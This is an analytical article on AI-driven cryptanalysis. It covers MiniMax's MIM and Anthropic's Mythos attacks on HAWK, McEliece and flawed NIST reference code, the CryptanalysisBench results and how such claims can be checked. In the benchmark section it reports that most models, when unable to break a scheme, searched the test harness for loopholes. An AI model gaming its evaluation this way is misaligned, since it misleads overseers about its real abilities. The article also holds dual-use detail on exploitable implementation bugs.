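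MIM's results are weak evidence of how much further those attacks will go. Its 94 keys show that key recovery on small, high-rate instances is now fast enough to run on one server. They would be more informative about real keys if we could see how the running time rises from the smallest solved instance to the largest. The range of 1.8 to 5.36 seconds is too narrow to show this without the corresponding sizes. With a tuned solver, steep growth might also not appear until the instances become large.

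Whether Classic McEliece is the only protection matters more for current users. Mullvad combines it with the lattice-based ML-KEM, so an attacker would have to defeat both. A system that uses Classic McEliece alone, or combines it only with an older method that a quantum computer could break, has more reason to prepare a replacement, because an attacker can record its traffic today and wait for key recovery to improve.

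### HAWK and the module lattice isomorphism problem

HAWK is a post-quantum signature scheme based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The simplest lattice consists of all points with whole-number coordinates. A HAWK secret key is a particular description of that lattice, a square matrix B of whole numbers. The public key is

Q = BᵀB,

where Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns exchanged. For example, if the rows of B are (2, 1) and (1, 1), the rows of Q are (5, 3) and (3, 2). Q contains the lengths of the lattice's describing vectors and the angles between them, but not their directions.

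Finding B from Q is a case of the lattice isomorphism problem, which is to find the rotation that turns one lattice into another. The problem is easy in two dimensions, but the smaller of HAWK's two parameter sets meant for real use has 1,024. An equivalent key is enough here too, such as B with two rows swapped or one row negated. To keep keys short, HAWK uses a module version of the problem, in which a few elements of a larger number system determine the whole matrix. As with ROLLO-I, this extra structure may also help an attacker.

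HAWK attracted interest because its signatures are short and its signing software needs only whole-number arithmetic. NIST had advanced it in the competition for additional signature schemes in May 2026, according to Saarinen's *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026).

Two months later Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a mathematical weakness in HAWK's design. 雷峰网 reports that the model took 60 hours to find the flaw, which experts had missed in more than two years of examining HAWK. People had chosen the research direction, and a single result of this kind cost around $100,000 in computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's process the next day. *Le modèle d'IA Claude Mythos d'Anthropic met en évidence une faiblesse*, on the French technology site Developpez, also reports an immediate withdrawal.

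Faisal reports that Anthropic's key recovery took nearly four hours on a 96-core server and MIM's took 30 minutes on one core. Elapsed time fell by a factor of about eight, and computing work fell by a factor of nearly 770, from almost 384 core-hours to half of one. This comparison is more convincing than the one for McEliece, because Faisal gives the hardware on both sides and names Anthropic as the source of the earlier result. It still depends on both attacks having used the same parameter set, which Faisal does not identify. HAWK has two parameter sets for real use and a smaller one that its designers defined as a challenge for cryptanalysts.

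The faster attack makes little difference to HAWK's standing. The scheme had lost its place in the competition four months earlier, and NIST had not standardised it, so few people, if any, are likely to have depended on it. The saving would also matter little to an attacker with a real target, because renting 384 core-hours costs tens of dollars at ordinary cloud prices, which anyone prepared to pay for a forged signature could already afford. 雷峰网 describes MIM's work on HAWK as an improvement to a known approach, so the work does not add a second, independent weakness.

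A 770-fold reduction in work amounts to nearly ten bits of security. Designers who tried to repair HAWK by enlarging its parameters to withstand only Anthropic's version of the attack would end up about ten bits short, or more if the advantage grows with parameter size. Other schemes that rely on module lattice isomorphism need the same recalculation. ML-DSA, NIST's main lattice-based signature standard, relies on different lattice problems, so a faster attack on HAWK does not carry over to it.

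## Errors in the reference code of competition entries

MIM also found mistakes in the reference code of NIST competition entries. MiniMax counts more than a dozen previously unreported bugs and names ten affected schemes. In DRS, RQC and LAC, a bug removes a protection the scheme is meant to provide. MiniMax says the errors in KCL and LEDAkem weaken security, but it doesn't report any loss of security for ISAP, Shamash, QC-MDPC KEM, REMUS-N1 and ForkAE.

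### What people use reference code for

Clarity matters more than speed in reference code, which NIST required each team to submit with its specification. Programmers consult the code when the specification is hard to follow, and researchers run experiments on it. Teams also use it to generate test vectors, which are lists of inputs and their correct outputs. Anyone who writes their own version can check it against these lists.

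A program can depart from its specification and still seem to work, because much of a scheme's security depends on how the program handles input that honest users never send. For example, a signature checker that accepted every signature would pass any test that used only valid ones.

Software in everyday use has such errors too. Claude Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in several major cryptographic libraries, and Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* attributes them to incorrect implementation.

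### DRS, RQC-128 and LAC-128

DRS is a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST dropped after the first round of its post-quantum competition. One mistyped operator in the official verification code lets anyone with the public key forge signatures for every parameter set. MIM needed no genuine signatures and took 0.1 to 0.8 seconds.

The fault is in the program that checks signatures, so it puts the people who rely on that program at risk. It does not expose the signer's secret key, and replacing the key would not help. A corrected program should reject the forgeries, including old ones, so recipients can recheck any signed documents they kept.

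DRS also had a design flaw that correcting the mistyped operator does not fix. In 2018 Yang Yu and Léo Ducas showed that its signatures leak information about the secret key. They estimated that an attacker with 100,000 signatures could reduce the security of one parameter set from the claimed 128 bits to below 80.

RQC, a KEM, reached the second round of NIST's competition. NIST dropped it and ROLLO in 2020, after the algebraic attacks on rank-metric schemes. RQC's reference code leaks information about the random values it generates, and MIM used the leak to recover messages from RQC-128 ciphertexts in 0.41 seconds. An eavesdropper who recovers such a message can read the session. Correcting the code protects only future sessions, because ciphertexts already recorded remain readable.

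LAC is a lattice-based KEM that also reached the second round. Its designers claimed security against chosen-ciphertext attacks, in which the attacker sends ciphertexts of their choice and observes how the receiver responds. When decryption fails, the receiver's program should return a value that reveals nothing useful. The LAC-128 reference code computes this value partly from memory it has not filled with the right data. According to MiniMax, this breaks the scheme's chosen-ciphertext security. MiniMax gives no running time and does not report that MIM recovered a secret key.

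The error matters most for a server that keeps one key for months and answers anyone who connects. If the two parties create a new key for every connection, an attacker has far fewer chances to test ciphertexts against each one.

This bug is easy to confuse with an earlier weakness in LAC's design, because both involve failed decryption. LAC works with unusually small numbers, which keeps its keys short but makes errors more common, and it relies on an error-correcting code to correct them. In 2019 cryptographers described how an attacker could use the few remaining failures to find some secret keys. Their attack applies even to a correct program, while the bug MIM found affects only programs that contain the same mistake.

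### The seven other entries

| Scheme | Type | Furthest stage in NIST's process | Security loss reported by MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| KCL | KEM | Post-quantum, round one | Weakened, amount not given |
| LEDAkem | KEM | Post-quantum, round two, as part of LEDAcrypt | Weakened, amount not given |
| QC-MDPC KEM | KEM | Post-quantum, round one | None stated |
| ISAP | Authenticated encryption | Lightweight, final round | None stated |
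| ForkAE | Authenticated encryption | Lightweight, round two | None stated |
| REMUS-N1 | Authenticated encryption | Lightweight, round one | None stated |
| Shamash | Authenticated encryption | Lightweight, round one | None stated |

KCL's code shortens a seed, the random value from which a program generates longer random data. A shorter seed can lower the security level no matter how hard the underlying problem is. LEDAkem's code sets some parameters to the wrong values. It is impossible to tell whether either program is easy to attack or has lost only a few bits of security without knowing the length of the shortened seed or the size of the parameter errors.

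For the other five schemes, MiniMax lists skipped core rounds, corrupted sampling and memory access outside the permitted area, but does not say which programs contain which errors. The sampling error is probably in QC-MDPC KEM, the only one of the five that generates key pairs. The other four are symmetric schemes, and skipping rounds would make them weaker than their designers specified. A stray memory access might crash the program, expose neighbouring data or have no visible effect. 雷峰网 (Leiphone) calls the bugs in the release fatal, but MiniMax's description does not support that for half of the named schemes.

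None of these errors can explain why NIST passed over an entry, because nobody had reported them when it made its choices. In 2020 four cryptographers found a large class of weak keys in LEDAcrypt's design and concluded that the flaw was fundamental to the system. Romulus, a sister design to REMUS from the same team, reached the final round. When Fluri and colleagues compiled their benchmark, they found no published practical attack on the full design of any of the ten schemes.

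### Abandoned code and the case of ISAP

Most of the ten programs are historical records. Fluri and colleagues link to the original packages for DRS, KCL and QC-MDPC KEM on NIST's website, but no standard requires anyone to run them. The main danger is that a student or product developer copies one as a starting point without knowing about the bug.

ISAP is still in use. It encrypts and authenticates data on small devices, and its designers built it to resist attackers who measure a chip's power consumption or disturb its operation. The project's home page, *Lightweight Authenticated Encryption*, recommends it for uses such as firmware updates. NIST chose Ascon instead in 2023, but ISAP's designers still offer code for it. The project's *Implementations* page describes a package with general versions and versions tuned for several processor families, from desktop computers to microcontrollers.

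Resistance to physical attacks does not protect against programming mistakes. Dobraunig, Eichlseder and colleagues (2022), in *NIST Update*, discussed new proofs and security arguments for ISAP and surveyed its implementations. Proofs about the design still hold if one program has a bug, but someone who runs that program cannot rely on them.

Other programmers have written their own versions of ISAP. Ramacher's *isap-aead 0.3.0* is written in Rust and has a copyright notice that runs to 2026. The standard library of the Zig programming language includes another version, and its documentation suggests considering ISAP for highly sensitive data when an attacker may have physical access to the device. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists a C++ version whose author followed the specification from NIST's final round.

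A version written from the specification does not automatically inherit an error in the designers' program, but it can have the same error if its author copied part of that program or changed correct code to match its output. Anyone who wrote an independent version of ISAP therefore needs to know what the ISAP error is and which files contain it. MiniMax's post attributes the error only to the reference implementation, and ISAP has four main variants.

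The question matters most to people who use the designers' package. MiniMax reports no attack on ISAP, so there is no reason to withdraw devices that use it. But a manufacturer should settle the question before shipping a new product, because the code that checks firmware updates is among the hardest to replace safely once a customer has the device.

In its account of the bugs, MiniMax mentions no correction or reply from the maintainers of any of the ten programs. For the abandoned entries, a warning beside the download would be more useful than a new version, because the original code is part of the competition's record.

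### Why test vectors missed the errors

Competition code has had bugs before. In early 2020 a developer writing a library of lightweight ciphers compared the second-round reference programs with their specifications. Lightweight Cryptography Primitives' *Bugs in the reference implementations* lists the discrepancies, which the developer considered minor. They include a missing line that left a special case unhandled, a loop that stopped one byte early and two functions that used different byte orders. The developer notified the designers and used corrected versions in the library.

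In one case the code rotated data to the right, although the specification required a left rotation. The published test vectors matched the code, so a program that followed the specification exactly would have failed the test. The developer kept the "bug" for compatibility, judging that the direction probably made no difference to security. With a more serious error, the same decision would spread a vulnerability to every compatible program.

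The error can also be in the specification, as it was for SPIX, another lightweight cipher. The developer found a misprint in its text, but the reference program was correct. When a program and its specification disagree, a test vector generated by the program cannot show which is right.

Even correct test vectors would probably not have exposed the worst errors in MiniMax's list, because they normally record honest use, in which one party signs or encrypts and the other verifies or decrypts successfully. The DRS program handles genuine signatures correctly, and the faulty part of LAC-128 runs only when decryption fails. Designers could catch more errors of this kind by also publishing invalid signatures and damaged ciphertexts, with the correct response to each.

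A more thorough check would be a computer proof that a program matches a formal specification for every possible input. Cryptographers have mostly reserved such proofs for important software because they take so much work. Saarinen expects AI to change that. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, slides from August 2026, he writes that even casual coding can now move to full formal models and equivalence checking, which used to be "too laborious". Such a proof would expose a wrong operator or a skipped round, but not a mistake in the formal specification, so somebody would still have to read the specification carefully.

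### Benchmarks built on faulty code

Fluri and colleagues deliberately left known bugs in some of their benchmark programs. They argue that correcting and rechecking every program would take too much work, and that each corrected version would differ from the code that cryptographers had published and evaluated. Instead, they label the successes that depend on a bug. Among schemes with known practical attacks, these made up about 22 per cent of successes for each of the five main models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker model, the share was nearly half.

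Readers need the labels to interpret the scores, because a model could raise an unlabelled total considerably just by getting better at finding coding mistakes.

Because MiniMax has published the DRS error, future models may learn about it from their training data, and a forgery against that program would then show little about their ability to find bugs. The benchmark's maintainers could correct the programs that MiniMax named and keep the originals as a separate test, which would be far less work than repairing all 191 tasks.

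Errors in reference code can also distort speed comparisons, because a program that skips rounds runs faster than the specified cipher would. Anyone who has published timings for the reference code of ISAP, ForkAE, REMUS-N1 or Shamash should check whether their version is affected.

### The limits of public code review

The oldest of the ten entries dates from November 2017 and the lightweight schemes from 2019, so 雷峰网 is wrong to say that cryptographers around the world had examined this code for more than a decade. DRS, KCL and QC-MDPC KEM also left the competitions after little more than a year.

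Even while an entry is still in contention, cryptographers scrutinize its code less than its mathematics. A design flaw can eliminate the candidate and makes a publishable paper, while a bug usually leads only to a corrected file. Cryptographers therefore have less incentive to spend weeks reading a program that its authors may soon replace.

The errors are nevertheless common. MiniMax names ten affected schemes, and in tests by Fluri and colleagues, earlier models used code errors to break ten others at full strength, including Blender. Together these are twenty of the 142 benchmark schemes without a known practical attack, or about one in seven. The true share is probably higher, because neither group set out to check every program for every kind of mistake.

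ISAP is the strongest evidence that public review misses errors. It remained in NIST's process for four years, reached the final round and attracted several independent implementations. The developer who compared programs with specifications in 2020 listed no bug in ISAP or ForkAE, although both were then second-round candidates. Comparing outputs may have been the wrong test, since a program can read memory it should not and still return the right answer. Automated tools that monitor memory use can catch many such errors, and competition organisers could run them on every entry before the first round.

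## Benchmark results, outside checks and designers' responses

MiniMax found its results on fourteen competition entries, including Waterfall and ForkAE, by running MIM on CryptanalysisBench, the benchmark that Fluri and colleagues published in July 2026. The company describes individual successes but gives no overall score. Anyone can check most of the attacks by running the published code, but it is much harder to find out how often MIM failed or how much help it had.

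### How the benchmark works

Fluri and colleagues sorted 191 schemes into two tiers. Tier 1 has 49 schemes with known practical attacks, nearly all of which NIST eliminated in the first or second round. Tier 2 has 142 schemes. Of these, 135 are competition entries for which the researchers found no published attack fast enough to use in the test. The other seven are a challenge set of well-known ciphers, including AES, ChaCha and PRESENT.

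Models attack the Tier 2 entries at full strength and in weakened versions. The challenge ciphers appear in shortened versions. In practice, nobody can yet break the longest ones, such as AES with seven of its ten rounds.

A model gets the scheme's reference code and, in the main test, two hours to write an attack program without human help. The attack must then win a security game against fresh keys. In some games the attacker chooses between two possibilities, so guessing would be right half the time. Fluri and colleagues therefore require at least 17 correct answers out of 20, which a guesser would manage about once in 800 attempts. Each model tries every scheme twice, and one success is enough.

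| Model | Tier 1, of 49 | Tier 2 at full strength, of 135 | Tier 2 in any version, of 142 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 6 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 8 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 9 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 10 | 31 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 12 | 61 |
| Claude Mythos 5, with sixteen hours | 47 | 21 | 75 |

Two older models did much worse on Tier 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke nine of the 49 schemes and Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none.

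Three of the benchmark's eight authors work at Anthropic, whose model ranked first. This probably had little effect on the scores, because a program decides whether each attack has succeeded. The program also has to resist exploitation, since most of the models spent their remaining time looking for loopholes in the test when they could not break a full-strength scheme. GPT-5.5 searched most aggressively, running hundreds of scripted sessions per attempt, but the setup had none.

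### Why a count of broken schemes can mislead

The five models broke fourteen schemes between them, but only four of these, SpoC, KINDI, LIMA and DAGS, had a fault in the design or specification. At least eight of Mythos 5's twelve full-strength breaks must therefore have come from errors in reference code. Most of its breaks of the nine schemes it added with sixteen hours also came from code errors.

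A simple count of the schemes that models have broken can also hide progress. Earlier models had already "broken" Blender, LOCKER and LAKE (later ROLLO-I) through faulty code. MIM's attacks on the designs of Blender and LOCKER are much stronger results, but they would not increase the count.

Fluri and colleagues used an AI model to help weaken the schemes by shrinking them, which sometimes introduced a flaw that the original does not have. Each of the five models got eight or nine of its successes by exploiting such a flaw. The researchers report these successes separately, as they do the code errors. Comparing MIM with earlier models would require the same breakdown from MiniMax.

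### What MiniMax reports, and what it leaves out

MiniMax writes that it tested MIM on Tier 2 "using the same setup as the original paper", but it doesn't say whether MIM had two hours per scheme or sixteen. It names Waterfall, Blender, LOCKER and ROLLO-I as examples of attacks on designs, then names ten schemes with errors in their code. It doesn't give a total or the number of attempts.

MIM's score cannot be calculated from the named schemes either. MiniMax describes completed attacks on seven of them: the four designs plus DRS, RQC-128 and LAC-128. It says that MIM exploited more than a dozen code errors, but for the other seven schemes it describes only the error and reports no recovered key, message or forgery. Mythos 5 broke 12 schemes in two hours and 21 in sixteen hours, so the published examples do not show that MIM breaks more schemes than Mythos 5.

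MIM's results look better if only design flaws count. MiniMax names four broken designs, while the five earlier models together found plain design flaws in two, SpoC and KINDI. However, cryptographers had already published theoretical attacks on Waterfall, Blender and ROLLO-I, and on LOCKER's successor. MIM turned known weaknesses into fast attacks. The flaws in SpoC and KINDI seem to have been new, as Fluri and colleagues knew of no earlier report of them.

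The earlier published attacks also limit what the test can show about reasoning. MiniMax presents the benchmark as a way to distinguish reasoning from recall of memorised papers, and says that MIM attacked Waterfall in a "blind run". Withholding the literature during a test does not remove it from a model's training data, and MIM's may well have included Fluhrer's attack on Waterfall or Klima's on Blender. Neither paper contains a method that finishes in seconds, so memory alone cannot explain the results, but knowledge of these attacks may have guided MIM's search.

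Fluri and colleagues tried to control for memorization by using AIMer, because the attack on its core was published after the models' reported training cutoffs. Four of six models recovered the secret with many public starting values. None did so with fifteen or fewer, although the published method needs only eleven, and none rediscovered that method. A comparable test of a new model would need an attack published after its training cutoff.

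### Schemes that MiniMax does not name

MiniMax names about a tenth of the Tier 2 schemes. The rest may have resisted MIM, or MIM may have broken some of them through errors that other models had already found, so a scheme's absence from the list is not a sign that it is secure.

The sixteen-hour test shows that one failure means little. With the extra time, Mythos 5 solved 57 problems that it had failed in two hours. In about 49 of these cases, it had already found the weakness in the shorter run and only needed more time to finish the attack. Chance also matters, because it failed twelve problems that it had solved before. On some of the problems it failed both times, it had a valid collision or recovered key but never submitted a working program.

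The challenge ciphers are a partial exception. A practical attack on seven-round AES would have been bigger news than anything in MiniMax's release, so MIM very probably found none. MiniMax could easily have left an attack on an obscure entry from 2008 off a list of examples, so the same reasoning does not apply to those entries.

### What outsiders can check

Cryptanalysis suits outside checking unusually well. As *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) points out, a program can directly test whether a candidate key decrypts a message or an attack meets its numerical target. The right test depends on the result:

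| Result | A convincing test |
|---|---|
| Collision in Waterfall or Blender | Hash both messages with a program written from the specification |
| Forgery on COLM | Choose a new secret key, answer only the permitted queries and see whether a correct program accepts the forgery |
| Key recovery on ROLLO-I or HAWK | Create a new key pair, provide only the public key and try the recovered key on new messages |
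| Solved McEliece challenge | Rebuild the public key from the recovered private key and compare it with the one TII published |
| Key recovery on eight-round ARADI | Choose a new key, supply the data the attack requires and compare the answer |
| Theoretical attacks on nine to twelve rounds of ARADI | Check the argument and the cost estimate by hand or with a proof checker |

The new keys are important because someone who generates a key pair already knows the secret, so a published example of a "recovered" key proves nothing by itself. TII's challenges avoid this problem because MiniMax did not create the keys.

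MiniMax argues that an attack script either recovers the secret or fails, which leaves "zero room for hallucination". That is true only of attacks that someone has run. It doesn't apply to the longer attacks on ARADI, which nobody can run, or to MiniMax's mistaken claim that Blender's collision resistance was previously unbroken, which no script can test.

Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic checks do not cover theoretical attacks, and suggest that models could instead prove such attacks in a formal proof system. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026), the cryptographer JP Aumasson complains that too many papers on attacking ciphers use their own notation for essentially the same technique. A common formal language would make it easier to check an estimate of the resources an attack needs when nobody can test that estimate by experiment.

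### A stricter standard for machine-found attacks

A program can win a game that has little to do with what a scheme's designers promised. Olejnik and Naskrecki therefore do not treat anything an AI agent generates as evidence. Their agents produce many possible attacks, almost none of which pass an exact test. To count as a finding, an attack needs an exact example that demonstrates it and at least one control, a comparison that can rule out other explanations. The researchers also check it against the paper that describes the scheme. A person then decides whether the result is a break, a lesser defect, or a gap in what the designers' guarantee covers.

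Some of MiniMax's work meets these criteria. Its practical attacks produce exact results, and MIM patched faulty code in LOCKER before attacking the underlying problem, so the errors are less likely to have caused the break. A similar control would be useful for DRS. If correcting the one mistyped operator stops every forgery, that would confirm that the error caused them.

MiniMax is less careful about comparing its results with the published record. Its post leaves out the 2020 change to ROLLO-I's parameters and the earlier collision attack on Blender. These omissions don't invalidate the attacks, but they make the results look more surprising than they are.

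The two groups differ most in how they report unsuccessful attacks. Olejnik and Naskrecki describe three targets on which they found no attack, only a narrower guarantee than readers might assume, and list them separately from the eight broken constructions. MiniMax's account of its benchmark run includes no unsuccessful attempts.

### Notice to designers and cryptographers' reactions

MiniMax's advance notice gave designers a chance to warn users, but it does not mean the designers have confirmed the findings. Abandoned entries such as Waterfall have few users to warn. A warning matters far more for ISAP, which developers still use, because MiniMax published its code on the same day as its papers.

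Anthropic gave some outside cryptographers two weeks to study its results on lattice cryptography before publishing them ten days after MiniMax's release. On the day of publication, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, released its own *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), which explained that the new attack required far too much computation to threaten NIST's standards. A similar review of MiniMax's work could have corrected the history of Blender and explained TII's misleading security labels before reporters repeated them.

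Before MiniMax's November release, cryptographers were already debating how good AI would become at breaking ciphers. In October, Matthew Green wrote a series of pessimistic posts about the chance that AI would vastly outperform people at it. Schneier (2026), in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, was more optimistic, trusting in cryptographers' tendency toward "over-engineering".

MIM's results give some support to each side. ARADI's extra rounds still make attacks on it impractical, as Schneier would expect. COLM is also over-engineered, but its second layer of encryption did not stop MIM's forgery, because extra computation doesn't help when the flaw is in how the parts fit together.

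Aumasson wrote in July that he expected language models to find errors in security proofs and in estimates of the resources attacks require. COLM probably failed because of a mistake in its proof, and if so, it is a good example of what he expected. The failure would also fit the title of his article, since the forgery does not break AES itself.

### What a designer can do

A designer who receives an attack report first has to find out whether the fault is in the code, the parameters or the design. Running the published attack program on a corrected copy of the code can rule out a programming error, and timing it at several parameter sizes can show roughly how quickly the running time grows.

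If the error is only in the code, the designer can correct it and tell anyone who may have copied the code. This is the obvious response for DRS, although its separate design flaw is a good reason not to revive the scheme. A corrected program should come with a test that the old one fails, so developers can tell which version they have.

Larger parameters can make a scheme secure again if the attack slows down sharply as the problem grows. SBC-VOLE's designers would need to show that it does before choosing new sizes. A safety margin based only on the published program would be too small, because other researchers will probably improve on that program.

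Some designs need a repair instead, as COLM probably does. A repair may block one attack but leave the underlying weakness in place, as happened with the repeated revisions of Layered ROLLO-I.

Withdrawing a scheme makes most sense when people might still adopt it. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that HAWK's designers confirmed Anthropic's finding and withdrew the scheme. They did so even though the attack was practical only against a small test version, as Aumasson notes.

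Designers can also dispute a result. If anyone can run the attack, they can hardly deny that it works, but they may reasonably object that it targets obsolete parameters or gives the attacker more access than the security claim allows. ROLLO's designers could object that MIM's attack targets obsolete parameters from the 2019 version. Theoretical attacks are easier to dispute because the computation they require is only estimated, and even the attackers may withdraw their estimate, as happened with RYDE.

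### Access to MIM and M4

Outsiders can run MIM's attacks but not the model itself. CoinLab reports that MiniMax offers neither a public interface to the model nor its weights, the files needed to run it. Qualified researchers can apply for access by email. Without access, nobody outside the company can measure how often MIM succeeds or how much its operators guided it.

A model with restricted access can still be scored independently. Fluri and colleagues tested Mythos 5 through their collaboration with Anthropic's researchers, but they could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because those models' safeguards blocked cryptanalysis work. MiniMax could let the benchmark's maintainers run MIM under supervision, and the maintainers could then publish a result for every scheme.

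MiniMax has also restricted M4, the flagship model it launched on 4 December 2026 and calls the most intelligent it has ever trained. Dobler (2026), in *MiniMax M4*, reports that the company reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and will release the weights later. CoinLab adds that only vetted research institutions will get a full "cyber edition".

MiniMax worries that M4 could break encryption, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026), which summarises a report in the *South China Morning Post*. The company's head of AI safety said an M4 model had broken several algorithms submitted to NIST. MIM's results fit that description, so MIM may be a version of M4, but the similarity does not prove it.

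Holding back the models does not protect schemes such as COLM, because the attack code is already public, but it may protect schemes that nobody has attacked yet. Delaying the release of M4's weights is probably the more important measure, since MiniMax can tighten the rules for a model on its own servers but cannot recall weights that other people have downloaded. The restrictions also keep the strongest tools from designers who want to test their own schemes before anyone uses them.

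In its response to Anthropic's lattice results, CIRG urged all frontier AI labs to work with cryptographers and to publish what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Anthropic had reported finding no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices. CIRG treated this, along with new theoretical results, as meaningful evidence that those systems are secure.

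The request was not addressed specifically to MiniMax, but the company could meet much of it without releasing MIM. It could publish the outcome for all 142 Tier 2 schemes, list the time and computing power spent on each, and say which successes depended on faulty code.
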